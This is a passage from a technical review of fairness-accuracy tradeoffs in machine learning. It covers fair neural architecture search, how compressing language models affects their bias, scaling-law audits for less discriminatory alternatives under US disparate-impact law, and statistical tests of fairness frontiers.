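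Adding training images of dark skin reduced the gaps more than most changes in architecture. When Sheng and colleagues trained six of the small networks with five times as many of these images, the gap fell from 0.452 to 0.182 for MnasNet 0.5 and from 0.197 to 0.137 for FaHaNa-Small. The difference between the best and worst of the six shrank from 25 points to less than 6.

Mecharbat, Marchisio and colleagues (2025), in *MoENAS*, looked for fair small networks in a different family, mixtures of experts. In certain layers of these networks, a router sends each piece of the input to one of several sub-networks, called experts. Each of nine layers can have between one and eight experts, which gives about 134 million designs. They trained 127 of these, fitted fast surrogate models to the results, and used Bayesian optimisation to search for designs with high accuracy, small differences between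 skin tones, robustness to poor light and little overfitting. They limited the search to networks with between 1 and 3 million parameters.

The networks were trained on COCO, a general collection of images, to classify whether a photograph contains a person. They were tested on FACET, which labels skin tone on a ten-point scale. MoENAS-S had the best fairness score, with an accuracy of 90.3% and 2.71 million parameters. Its accuracy was 95.6% on the lightest skin and 90.6% on the darkest, a gap of 5.0 points. MobileViTv2, the design the search was based on, had an accuracy of 87.0% with 1.11 million parameters and a gap of 8.2 points. The 14 existing networks had an average gap of 9.7 points in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 14.1.

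The search appears to have scored candidates on FACET, the same dataset used for the published results, so those results probably have the same optimistic bias as AutoxgboostMC's validation gaps. The improvement in accuracy and gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but measuring how much would require fresh data.

Mecharbat and colleagues report that larger versions of existing networks are more accurate and less fair, the reverse of what Sheng and colleagues observed. But their detailed results include three families at two sizes each, and the larger version had the smaller gap in two of them (8.7 points against 10.5, and 7.5 against 10.4) and an almost equal gap in the third. Neither study therefore establishes a general effect of size. The studies also used different tasks, and Sheng and colleagues trained every network from scratch, whereas Mecharbat and colleagues started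 from networks pre-trained on another dataset.

### Shrinking a network after training

Many developers train a large network first and compress it afterwards. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero or removes whole layers. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16. In *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), 4-bit quantization reduced the file size of a language model with 8 billion parameters from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes. Pruning half of the weights did not reduce the file size, because the zeros were still stored.

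Compression lets researchers compare a large and a small version of the same trained model. In the largest recent comparison of methods, *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 pruning and quantization methods to three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They measured bias as the share of test items on which a model scores the stereotypical answer higher than the alternative. The items came from two tests, WinoBias, which covers gender and occupations, and BBQ, which asks questions about people from different social groups.

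Overall scores often hardly changed while the scores for particular groups moved in opposite directions. With one method of 3-bit quantization, stereotypical preferences on WinoBias rose by about 6 percentage points for items about men and fell by about 4 for items about women, leaving the total almost unchanged. Removing 15% of the layers raised them by about 7 points for items about men and lowered them by about 9 for items about women.

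Shifts for narrower groups were larger still. Pruning two of every four weights in one model reduced stereotypical answers about secretaries by 53 points (95% interval −78 to −14), while the overall score fell by 2. The biggest increase that Wu and colleagues highlight, 37.5 points for questions about Down's syndrome, has an interval from −17 to +74, so it could be noise. These are also the most extreme results from many combinations of group, model and method, so some large shifts would appear by chance.

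Factual recall showed a similar pattern. After mild compression, models gave wrong answers to between 22% and 35% of the factual questions they had previously answered correctly, even though overall accuracy looked stable. Two versions of a model can have similar accuracy and still disagree about many cases, like the near-optimal rule lists for COMPAS.

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compared short tests with open-ended writing on a 27-billion-parameter model, quantized from 16 bits per weight down to about 1.1. At every level, the model refused 98% of directly harmful requests and gave the unbiased answer to about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions. But in the open-ended answers, a judge model from an unrelated family found a stereotype about a quarter of the time.

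It is less clear whether compression causes these stereotypes. With the independent judge, their rate was nearly flat (23.8% at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit). With a smaller judge from the same family as the tested model, the rates were 4.2%, 5.3% and 7.8%. On a different set of open-ended prompts, the rate rose between 4 and 2 bits with both judges, from 13.5% to 23.0% with the independent one. Ferrara describes the increase as provisional, but in the title and abstract he attributes the bias to quantization more firmly than these results allow.

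Ferrara proposes that rounding the weights changes some behaviours and not others because it adds something like random noise to the model's preference for one answer over another. The noise reverses a preference three times its typical size about 0.1% of the time, and a preference half its typical size 31% of the time. Training reinforces refusals strongly, so they should survive rounding, while the preference for avoiding a stereotype in free text may be weaker. He says this explanation is consistent with the measurements but not proven.

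### Why studies of compression disagree

Wu and colleagues list conflicting earlier results. Some studies found that pruning and quantization increase errors for under-represented groups at every level of compression, while others found that moderate quantization improves fairness. Studies have also linked quantization both to lower stereotype scores and to worse fairness when a model performs a task.

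Whether compression appears to make a model fairer depends largely on the choice of measure. On a test of paired sentences, a model counts as unbiased if it picks the stereotypical sentence half the time. Suppose a model does so 65% of the time and compression turns half of its choices into random guesses. The rate falls to 57.5%, so the model looks fairer. On a test with three possible answers, where the unbiased answer is "not stated", the same damage would reduce a score of 76% to about 55%, so the model would look less fair.

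Von Rad and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results fit it. They scored seven methods relative to the original model, with 100 meaning no change. On the model with 8 billion parameters, a severe form of pruning reduced the knowledge score to 61 but the fairness score only to 94. A mild form of quantization reduced the knowledge score to 99.8 and the fairness score to 68. The same quantization method scored 103 for fairness on another model, so studies of the two models could easily reach different conclusions.

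Across the 17 pairs of model and method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained fairness was 0.36. This was not statistically significant, since with so few pairs the correlation would have to be at least about 0.48. Performance is clearly an unreliable guide to fairness here, but the result doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

Averaging over groups adds to the confusion, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The labels for compression are also confusing. Ferrara measured the storage of one "2-bit" model and found that it used 2.8 bits per weight, because some parts of it keep a higher precision. Two studies of "2-bit quantization" may therefore have compressed their models to different degrees.

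### Pruning and quantization designed to limit bias

A common method of pruning, SparseGPT, removes the weights that matter least to each layer's output on a sample of text and adjusts the others to compensate. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, add pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". If X₀ and X₁ are a layer's inputs for the two sentences and W and Ŵ are its weights before and after pruning, the method minimises

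½‖WX₀ − ŴX₀‖² + ½‖WX₁ − ŴX₁‖² + ‖W(X₀ − X₁) − Ŵ(X₀ − X₁)‖².

The first two terms keep the output for each sentence close to the original. The third keeps the difference between the two outputs close to its original value.

The extra term changes which weights the method removes. Suppose one input feature is 1 for both sentences and another is 1.2 for one sentence and 0.4 for the other. If the features do not interact and their weights are equal, a weight's importance is proportional to the sum of its squared inputs, which is 2.0 for the first feature and 1.6 for the second. Standard pruning would remove the second weight. The new term adds twice the squared difference between the inputs, 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, which raises the second sum to 2.88 and leaves the first at 2.0, so the method removes the first weight instead.

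The table gives the percentage of questions on two benchmarks that a model correctly answered with "not stated" after a quarter of its weights were pruned.

| Model | Unpruned: UnQover, BBQ | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1, 76.4 | 35.6, 67.1 | 60.5, 70.7 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 17.4, 41.6 | 17.8, 37.0 | 21.5, 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.2, 86.3 | 70.6, 85.4 | 74.4, 86.6 |

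The new method did better than SparseGPT in all six comparisons, with about the same general accuracy and ability to predict text. Its gain on Vicuna was small, and on BBQ it recovered less than half of the score Llama had lost to pruning. Ordinary pruning improved Llama's score on UnQover but lowered it on BBQ, so studies that use different benchmarks can reach different conclusions about the same model.

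Llama's rise from 30.1 to 60.5 on UnQover after pruning is hard to explain from the formula, because the objective is to preserve the original model's behaviour. Pruning may have made this model more likely to answer "not stated", which the benchmark rewards whatever the reason for the answer.

Ferrara cites Al Hakim and colleagues, who protect the weights most important for bias during quantization and find the resulting damage worst in languages other than English. Standard quantization methods choose which weights to protect using text that tests general ability, so they don't specifically protect those that limit bias.

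### What a change in size isolates

Parameter count, the ability to fit data and ease of understanding can change independently. Flooding lowered the error of the widest CelebA network at the 10-point limit from 6.07 to 4.67 without changing its parameter count, a much larger change than the 0.29 points between widths 5 and 64 with plain MinDiff. Adding experts to a network raises its parameter count but hardly changes the number of parameters used for one prediction, which Jo and colleagues' decision complexity is meant to count. Quantization does not change the parameter count.

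None of these changes produces a model that a person could follow. The smallest Waterbirds classifier has only ten coefficients, fewer than some of the scoring systems for credit. But each coefficient applies to a random mixture of features from a pre-trained network, so the coefficients reveal almost nothing about how the classifier works. A language model with half of its 8 billion weights removed still has 4 billion. These experiments are evidence about saving memory and computing time under fairness requirements, but they can't replace the experiments on small trees and scoring systems as evidence about interpretability.

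The compression studies also measure a different kind of fairness. A stereotype benchmark records which sentence or answer a model favours. It has no applicants, recorded outcomes or approval rates, so a 6-point change on WinoBias has no equivalent on the δ axis of a frontier. A lender using a compressed language model to screen applicants would have to measure approval rates and true positive rates by group before and after compression, because the model's writing could become more stereotyped without its decisions changing, or the reverse.

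Most compression studies also set no fairness limit, so they show how a model's bias changes as it shrinks but not how much error a fairness limit would add at each size. Of the network experiments described here, only those on CelebA provide the numbers needed to estimate this added error at several sizes.

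## Predicting a large model's frontier from small models

Tracing the frontier of a large commercial model would require training many models of that size, each with a different fairness penalty, which costs far more than training the original model once. Regulators, auditors and people who believe a model has discriminated against them can rarely pay for this, and they usually lack the developer's data. They could trace a frontier with small networks, but a large network may reach combinations of accuracy and fairness that small ones cannot.

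Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose training small models, fitting a formula called a scaling law to their frontiers, and extrapolating it to the size of the large model. They designed the method for cases under US discrimination law, in which a plaintiff may have to prove that a fairer model of equal quality was available.

### The less discriminatory alternative

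Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in employment. A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on one group. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes the three steps of such a case under the statute:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
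2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff shows that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact, known as a less discriminatory alternative.

Cen and colleagues map these steps onto a chart of loss against fairness gap. The first step establishes the contested model's gap, and the second establishes its loss. In the third, the plaintiff must show that some other model has a smaller gap and no higher loss, which would mean the contested model is not on the frontier.

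### How far agencies still enforce the rule

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability, although Congress has not changed Title VII. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the change to an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then planned by 30 September 2025 to close almost all pending charges based only on disparate impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*.

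In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its guidelines on hiring tests are unconstitutional. The Office reads disparate-impact liability as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On this reading, an employer needs only a rational business purpose for a practice, and the plaintiff's alternative must match that practice in both cost and effectiveness. If either match is "reasonably debatable", the plaintiff has not proved enough. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

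The opinion does not bind the courts. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that employers' duties and potential liability still depend on existing case law. Scott (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, argued in a letter to the EEOC's chair that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disparate-impact analysis. In its review *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the law firm Seyfarth sees an opening for private plaintiffs to challenge hiring software.

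The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, amended its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. Under the new rule, the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The regulator had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact when supervising lenders. Mortgage lenders can still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws are unaffected, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

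As of late 2026, this makes private plaintiffs and state authorities the more likely users of the method. In 2025, Cen and colleagues could still cite a 2023 CFPB report that required lenders to search their credit models for less discriminatory alternatives.

### The assumed population

A claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, the number of parameters N in the contested model and the number of records D it was trained on. The developer would have to supply all of these except perhaps the test data. This is much less than the model itself or the full training set, which developers often withhold as trade secrets.

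Cen and colleagues measure performance by cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers are trained to minimise. The model gives each person a score f between 0 and 1. The loss for that person is −ln f if their outcome is positive and −ln(1 − f) if it is negative. These losses are then averaged over everyone. A score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 for a positive outcome and 1.61 for a negative one. Scoring everyone 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69.

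Their fairness measure is demographic parity applied to scores instead of decisions, so the gap Δ is the difference between the groups' average scores. If everyone in one group scores 0.45 and everyone in the other scores 0.55, Δ is only 0.10, but a cut-off of 0.5 rejects everyone in the first group and approves everyone in the second. Disparate-impact cases often compare selection rates, so a claimant would also have to show that a smaller gap in scores means a smaller gap in selections.

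The theorem assumes a simple population. A person belongs to group 1 with probability π and otherwise to group 0. Their features X are independent of their group, and the probability of a positive outcome is

σ(g(X) − ζA),

where A is the group (0 or 1), g is any function of the features, ζ ≥ 0 is the disadvantage of group 1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability. With ζ = 0.5, a person whose chance would be 50% in group 0 has a chance of 38% in group 1.

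The proof analyses a model trained on altered data, in which ζ has a different value, instead of solving the constrained problem of minimising loss at a given gap. With ζ = 0 in the altered data, group membership makes no difference to the outcome, so the best model gives both groups the same average score. Larger values of ζ produce larger gaps. On the real population, the trained model's loss has three parts: the unavoidable loss from random outcomes, the loss from learning the altered probabilities instead of the real ones, and the extra loss from having a limited model and limited data.

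Under the symmetry assumption, a network of a given size, trained on a given number of records, falls short of the best possible predictor by the same amount whatever value ζ has in the altered data. The network's average score also differs from the best predictor's average by the same amount in both groups. Cen and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for large networks on sophisticated tasks, but expect it to fail when some versions of the data are trivial to learn.

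### The formula and its constants

Write u = c″ − Δ for the average score of group 1. With some terms combined, the bound on the loss of a model on the frontier is

loss ≤ B(N,D) + c·[−c′ ln(1 − u) − (1 − c′) ln u + c′u/(2(1 − u)) + (1 − c′)(1 − u)/(2u)] + ε.

In the derivation the constants have these meanings:

- c is π, group 1's share of the population.
- c′ is the share of group 1 with a negative outcome.
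- c″ is the average score of group 0.
- B is the part of the loss that does not depend on the gap. It consists of group 0's unavoidable loss, weighted by that group's share, and the shortfall from limited size and data.
- ε is the error from approximating the logarithms. It depends on how lopsided the distribution of group 1's scores is.

The first two terms in the brackets are the loss if everyone in group 1 received the same score u. The last two allow for variation among the group's scores, and the proof uses the largest possible variance for scores between 0 and 1 with average u.

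For B, Cen and colleagues borrow a form from research on large language models:

B(N,D) = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄.

C₁ is the level that B approaches as the model and dataset grow. C₂ sets the total gain available from growth, and C₃ and C₄ set how quickly the gains from more parameters and more data diminish.

Size appears only in B and the gap appears only in the other terms, so enlarging the model lowers every point on the curve by the same amount. In the notation used for trees, the loss added by fairness, C(δ,k), is the same for every k when measured in cross-entropy. This follows from the symmetry assumption, so the formula cannot be used to test whether fairness adds more loss to small models or to large ones.

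### Fitting the curve with seven models

The claimant trains small networks to minimise cross-entropy plus λ times the fairness gap, each with a different weight λ, and measures each network's loss and gap on test data. The lower convex hull of these points, the connected line segments that bound them from below, serves as the small models' frontier. The claimant repeats this for other small values of N and D if the budget allows, then fits the constants to the results. Substituting the contested model's N and D gives the predicted frontier.

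At least seven models are needed because there are seven unknowns (C₁ to C₄, c, c′ and c″). The models cannot all have the same size and training set, because a single frontier determines only c, c′, c″ and the total B. Finding C₁ to C₄ from B requires results from at least four combinations of N and D, for example four models on one frontier and one model at each of three other combinations. Fixing C₃ and C₄ at 0.5, as researchers often do, reduces this to two combinations.

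Fitting seven unknowns to seven points leaves no data to check the fit. Each of the seven models would also have to lie exactly on its frontier, and one poorly trained network could distort the whole prediction. Cen and colleagues advise training more than seven models.

### The synthetic experiments

They trained 1,200 networks for each experiment. Each dataset had 10,000 invented people with 20 normally distributed features. Two of the features determined each person's group, to break the assumption that features and group are independent. A small random network served as g, and outcomes followed the formula for the assumed population.

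The trained networks had two hidden layers of 80, 160, 320 or 640 units, which gives 8,080, 28,960, 109,120 or 423,040 parameters. For each size, Cen and colleagues used three random seeds and 100 values of λ between −3 and 5. A negative λ rewards a large gap. They included negative values to test the formula's prediction that loss rises again when a model is forced to be very unfair.

They fitted the formula twice in each experiment. The first fit follows the frontiers of all four network sizes. The second follows the smallest network's frontier and extrapolates to the others, with constants chosen so that the curves lie below the larger networks' measured frontiers. C₄ was 0.5 throughout.

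| Experiment | Fit | c | c′ | c″ | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π = 0.2, ζ = 0.5 | all sizes | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.92 | −0.285 | 55 | 0.7 |
| π = 0.2, ζ = 0.5 | extrapolated | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.92 | −1.205 | 150 | 0.8 |
| π = 0.4, ζ = 2 | all sizes | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.195 | 9 | 0.5 |
| π = 0.4, ζ = 2 | extrapolated | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 11.25 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the part of the loss that depends on size and data is 55(N^−0.7 + D^−0.5). Cen and colleagues report that this one set of constants matches the four frontiers well but not perfectly, and that the loss at zero gap changes with N almost exactly as predicted. They judge the match from plots and give no numerical measure of error.

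This is good evidence that a single curve, moved up or down, can describe networks of different sizes on these data. It is much weaker evidence that the curve can predict a larger network's frontier, because the constants in the first fit were chosen using all four frontiers. The second fit does extrapolate, but Cen and colleagues knew the larger networks' results when they chose its constants. They say they had not optimised training for the larger networks, so the true frontier probably lies below the measured one. If so, we cannot tell from the measured frontiers whether the extrapolation was correct or too optimistic.

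The fitted constants also don't match the quantities they represent in the derivation. For example, c represents group 1's share of the population, which was 0.2 in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second. The fitted values were 0.16 or 0.12 in the first and 0.08 or 0.06 in the second, so c fell by half when it should have doubled. Cen and colleagues allow that the constants may not match exactly, but a difference this large suggests that the formula fits because its shape is flexible. The fit is therefore little evidence for the assumptions behind the formula.

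### A prediction at two sizes

The first row of the table can be used to predict the frontiers of the smallest and largest networks. This calculation takes D to be the full 10,000 records, because only this reading of D makes the two fits for that experiment give similar losses for the smallest network. The data term is then 55 × 10,000^−0.5 = 0.550. The size term, 55 × N^−0.7, is 0.101 for the smallest network (8,080 parameters) and 0.006 for the largest (423,040 parameters). Adding the two terms and C₁ = −0.285 gives B = 0.366 for the smallest network and B = 0.271 for the largest.

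At a gap of 0.05, u is 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87, and the four terms in the brackets are 0.224, 0.124, 0.368 and 0.066. They add up to 0.783, and multiplying by c = 0.16 gives 0.125. The predicted loss is therefore 0.491 for the small network and 0.397 for the large one.

| Gap Δ | Part that depends on the gap | Loss, N = 8,080 | Loss, N = 423,040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.164 | 0.530 | 0.435 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.491 | 0.397 |
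| 0.10 | 0.114 | 0.480 | 0.385 |
| 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.479 | 0.384 |

The predicted loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.125, and moving from there to parity raises it by 0.051 at both sizes. With the constants from the second row of the earlier table, which Cen and colleagues also consider a reasonable fit, the increase is 0.038, about a quarter smaller.

Suppose the contested model has 423,040 parameters, a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.12. The first fit predicts that a network of that size can reach the same loss with a gap of 0.042, and the second predicts 0.033. If either prediction is right, a less discriminatory alternative exists.

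Extrapolating to more data is far less reliable, because the experiments never varied D. With 20,000 records instead of 10,000, the first fit predicts a loss of 0.24 for the largest network at a gap of 0.05. The second predicts −0.05, which is impossible because cross-entropy cannot be negative. The cause is the negative values of C₁, which is group 0's share of the unavoidable loss in the derivation and so cannot be below zero. A claimant therefore could not apply these constants to a developer's larger dataset, although the proposed method requires this step.

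### What an upper bound proves

An upper bound on attainable loss can help a plaintiff show that a better model exists. It does so if, at some smaller fairness gap, the bound is no higher than the contested model's loss. A defendant cannot use the bound to show that no better model was available, because even if it is above the contested model's loss at every smaller gap, the true frontier could be anywhere below it.

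Cen and colleagues call their method conservative because the formula is an upper bound and because the best models a claimant finds cannot be better than the best possible ones. Both reasons hold in theory, but the procedure weakens them.

The first problem is that fitting replaces the bound with a curve drawn through data, which can lie above or below the true frontier. The fitted version also leaves out ε, which could be positive. Cen and colleagues suggest choosing a curve that lies entirely below the observed points, reasoning that no model can be better than the true frontier. That is sensible for estimating the frontier, but a claimant who used such a curve would be relying on models better than any that had been trained.

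The size of the safety margin is also unknown. Cen and colleagues describe the bound as tight in the sense that it becomes an equality when g is constant. In that case everyone in group 1 has the same score, so the variance is zero, but the final formula still includes the largest possible variance. At a gap of zero, the variance terms make up about two thirds of the part that depends on the gap (0.107 of 0.164 with the first set of constants). A bound computed with the theorem's own values of c, c′ and c″, if they were known, could therefore be far too high. This is hidden when the constants are fitted, because their values change to compensate.

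The lower convex hull, like a weighted sum, also misses non-dominated models that lie above the line between their neighbours. Averaging two networks' scores would reach that line, but the pair has 2N parameters instead of N.

The hull also selects the lowest points among 300 networks per size, all measured on the same 2,000 test records. Only about 400 of those records belong to group 1 when π is 0.2. Some networks score well by chance, as in the searches over tabular models, so the measured frontier can lie below the true one, and the bound includes no margin for this error.

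### Whether the results carry over to real data

The experiments relaxed only one assumption about the population. Every member of group 1 still had the same disadvantage ζ in log-odds, and the test data still came from the same population as the training data. In real records, a group's disadvantage may vary from person to person or come from differences in recorded features. The 200 applicants in the theory section are an extreme case, because ζ is zero and the entire gap comes from features that are distributed differently between the groups.

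The symmetry assumption may fail too. In the CelebA experiments, the MinDiff penalty had little effect on wide networks without regularisation. If penalties work differently at different sizes, the frontiers that claimants can trace will not be one curve shifted up or down. Those experiments measured equal opportunity, so they cast doubt on the assumption but do not refute it.

The range of sizes is also small. The largest network had 52 times as many parameters as the smallest. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 19,000 times larger than that largest network. Cen and colleagues list real datasets and larger experiments as future work. Until someone runs those experiments, a claimant has no measured error rate for a prediction about a commercial model.

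### From existence to reasonable cost

Even if a better model exists, the developer may not have been able to find it. Cen and colleagues argue that the further a model is from the frontier, the fewer resources the developer would have needed to improve on it. The contested model in the example has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.12. The first fit predicts that a network with about 77,000 parameters is enough to match that loss with a gap of 0.10. A developer that had trained a network with 423,040 parameters clearly had the resources to train the smaller one.

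But the number of parameters measures only part of the effort required. The developer would also have had to try different penalties, check the resulting models and decide when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats that decision as an optimal stopping problem, in which the developer keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity justifies another attempt. Cen and colleagues also cite a proof by Laufer and colleagues that finding the *least* discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general. However, a plaintiff needs only a better model, which may be much easier to find.

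US agencies disagree about how much extra cost the law allows. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* quotes the US housing department's statement that an alternative does not fail "simply because there will be some amount of increased cost". The Office of Legal Counsel would reject any costlier alternative. Under its standard, an extrapolated curve with several plausible fits would probably count as debatable evidence.

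The alternative must also be lawful. The models in the theorem may use group membership as an input, and in the experiments a network could infer it from two features. Cen and colleagues note that some lawyers would treat the use of a protected attribute as intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further in its opinion, arguing that even a race-neutral action is discriminatory if its purpose is to alter racial balance. The office does not discuss machine learning, but its argument could extend to training with a penalty on the gap between racial groups. A frontier drawn from such models could then show only that an unlawful alternative exists.

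Other kinds of evidence avoid some of these difficulties. A competitor's product that is fairer and equally effective proves that an alternative exists and is feasible. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends that developers compare different model families before tuning any of them, which would leave a record of the alternatives they considered. Exact solvers can certify the range of gaps for small scoring systems. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) provides a statistical test for whether an alternative exists.

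Cen and colleagues say they cannot predict whether courts would accept an extrapolated frontier as proof. They suggest it could at least support a renewed request for data and model access that a judge had refused. The method suits this purpose better, because a plaintiff asking for access needs only to show that a better model plausibly exists and, once granted access, could test the prediction on the developer's own data.

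## How certain an estimated frontier is

Even a plaintiff with the developer's records would have to estimate the frontier from a sample of people, and a different sample would give a different curve. Sampling causes two opposite errors. A model trained on few records is usually worse than the best model of its size, so trained models tend to lie above the true frontier. But when an analyst scores many models on the same records and keeps the best, some of those models scored well by chance, which pushes the estimated curve down. An analyst who uses the same records to choose and score the models usually ends up with a curve that is too low.

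### Luck, complexity and small groups

The lowest measured error found by searching a class of models is, on average, lower than the lowest true error in that class. The model with the lowest true error has a measured error that is correct on average, but the search reports the lowest measured error of any model, which is never higher than that model's and often lower. With a fairness limit, this reasoning holds only approximately, because chance can push the best model's measured gap above the limit. In a large class, though, chance usually brings other models' measured gaps under the limit.

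The problem grows with complexity because a larger class has more models that can fit the records well by chance. If a search picks the best of m models on n records, the winner's measured error understates its true error by at most √(ln m / (2n)) on average. With 5,000 records and 17 yes-or-no features, this limit is 3.4, 5.0 and 7.3 percentage points for trees of depth 2, 3 and 4. The real understatement is smaller because many trees make nearly the same predictions. Still, an analyst who compares depths on training records may mistake some of it for a benefit of complexity and overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using a simpler tree.

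Small groups make the fairness gap especially uncertain. Suppose a model's true positive rates are 0.80 in one group and 0.75 in another, and an analyst measures them on 400 and 50 people. The standard errors are

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.020 and √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50) = 0.061.

The standard error of the difference is √(0.020² + 0.061²) = 0.064. In 95% of samples, the measured difference will be within 0.126 of the true 0.05, or between −0.08 and 0.18. The smaller group contributes 90% of the variance, so doubling its size lowers the standard error to 0.048, while doubling the larger group lowers it only to 0.063. Reducing that margin of 0.126 to 0.05 would take about 750 people from the smaller group, all with a positive outcome. If a quarter of the group has that outcome, the analyst needs records on about 3,000 of its members.

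Reporting the gap as an absolute value adds another bias. If the true rates were equal and the standard error were still 0.064, the measured gap would average about 0.05, because chance differences in either direction count as unfairness. A single fair model therefore tends to look less fair than it is. Picking the fairest-looking of many models tends to have the opposite effect.

### Testing whether a fairer rule exists

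Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, provide a statistical test of whether a decision rule lies on the frontier. They plot each rule by its error in each of two groups and measure unfairness by the difference between the errors. Whether one rule dominates another therefore depends on both errors and the gap between them. They take this frontier from *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which assumes full knowledge of the population. For the 200 applicants in the theory section, the frontier is a single point because the most accurate rule has an error of 0.18 in both groups.

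The pairs of errors that all possible rules can reach form a convex set, since a lottery between two rules reaches every point on the line between them. The support function describes such a set completely. For a direction q = (q₁, q₂), it is

h(q) = the largest value of q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ over all attainable error pairs (e₁, e₂).

With positive weights, −h(−q) is the lowest weighted error that any rule can reach. The analyst can estimate it without searching through rules, because the best rule takes whichever decision has the lower expected weighted loss for each combination of features. The estimate is the average of these losses over the sample. Because the set is convex, using weighted sums misses no relevant part of the boundary.

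Suppose a contested rule has errors of 0.20 and 0.30 for two groups. With equal weights, its weighted error is 0.25, which is 3 percentage points too high if the lowest attainable value is 0.22. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its weighted error is 0.21. If that is the lowest attainable value for those weights, the rule is on the frontier. A better rule exists only if the contested rule's weighted error is above the minimum for every choice of weights. These choices include negative weights on one group's error, because narrowing the difference between the groups can justify raising the error of the group that does better.

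The test statistic comes from the smallest shortfall over all weights. Liu and Molinari prove that the error in the estimated support function shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is approximately normal in all directions jointly. This result can be used to calculate how large a shortfall chance alone could produce. The null hypothesis is that no better rule exists, so a failure to reject it does not show that the contested rule is on the frontier.

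The same theory gives a test of whether to ban group membership as an input. If each group has a lower error than the other under the rule that suits it best, a ban makes every point on the frontier worse. If one group has the lower error under both of these rules, Liang and colleagues call the inputs group-skewed. Raising both groups' errors for the sake of fairness can be justified only in the group-skewed case.

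The 2024 version makes demanding assumptions. Expected losses must be smooth functions of the features, with at least 1.5 derivatives per feature, or 30 for 20 features. Analysts must also add a little random noise to yes-or-no features. In a revised version with the same title, Molinari and Liu (2025) use a debiased machine-learning estimator, which corrects for errors in the predictive models it relies on. They apply it to algorithms for hospital care management and find alternatives that are both fairer and more accurate.

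### When outcomes exist only for accepted people

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so error rates for accepted applicants may not hold for those it rejected. The October 2026 draft of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends the test to such data. It also separates the fairness measure from the accuracy measure, so an analyst can use the demographic parity gap, which does not depend on outcomes.

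One version of the method requires no assumption about why outcomes are missing. The analyst fills in every missing outcome so that the contested rule's decision counts as correct. Any rule that is still more accurate than the contested one would be more accurate whatever the missing outcomes were.

Suppose the contested rule rejects 100 applicants with identical features, and an earlier policy lent to 70 of them, of whom 56 repaid. Even if the other 30 would all have defaulted, rejecting everyone makes 56 mistakes and approving everyone makes 14 + 30 = 44, so approval makes at least 12 fewer mistakes. If the earlier policy had lent to only 60, of whom 48 repaid, the same assumption would give 48 mistakes for rejection and 52 for approval, and the data could not show which is more accurate. More than half of such applicants must be known repayers to show that rejecting them is less accurate,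 so a lender that approves few of them cannot collect enough evidence.

When this test shows that the contested rule is off the frontier, the theorem gives a specific alternative. Whatever the missing outcomes are, this alternative lowers both groups' errors by at least a known amount and does not widen the gap. It does not use group membership, which avoids one of the legal objections to a less discriminatory alternative. However, the theorem requires both good and bad outcomes on record for every combination of features, so it does not cover people the lender always rejected.

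The other version assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, acceptance is unrelated to the outcome. The analyst can then weight each accepted person to also represent similar people who were rejected, so someone with a 25% chance of acceptance counts as four people. The assumption fails if loan officers relied on interviews or other unrecorded information. Accepted people who had a very low chance of acceptance also get large weights, which makes the estimates noisy.

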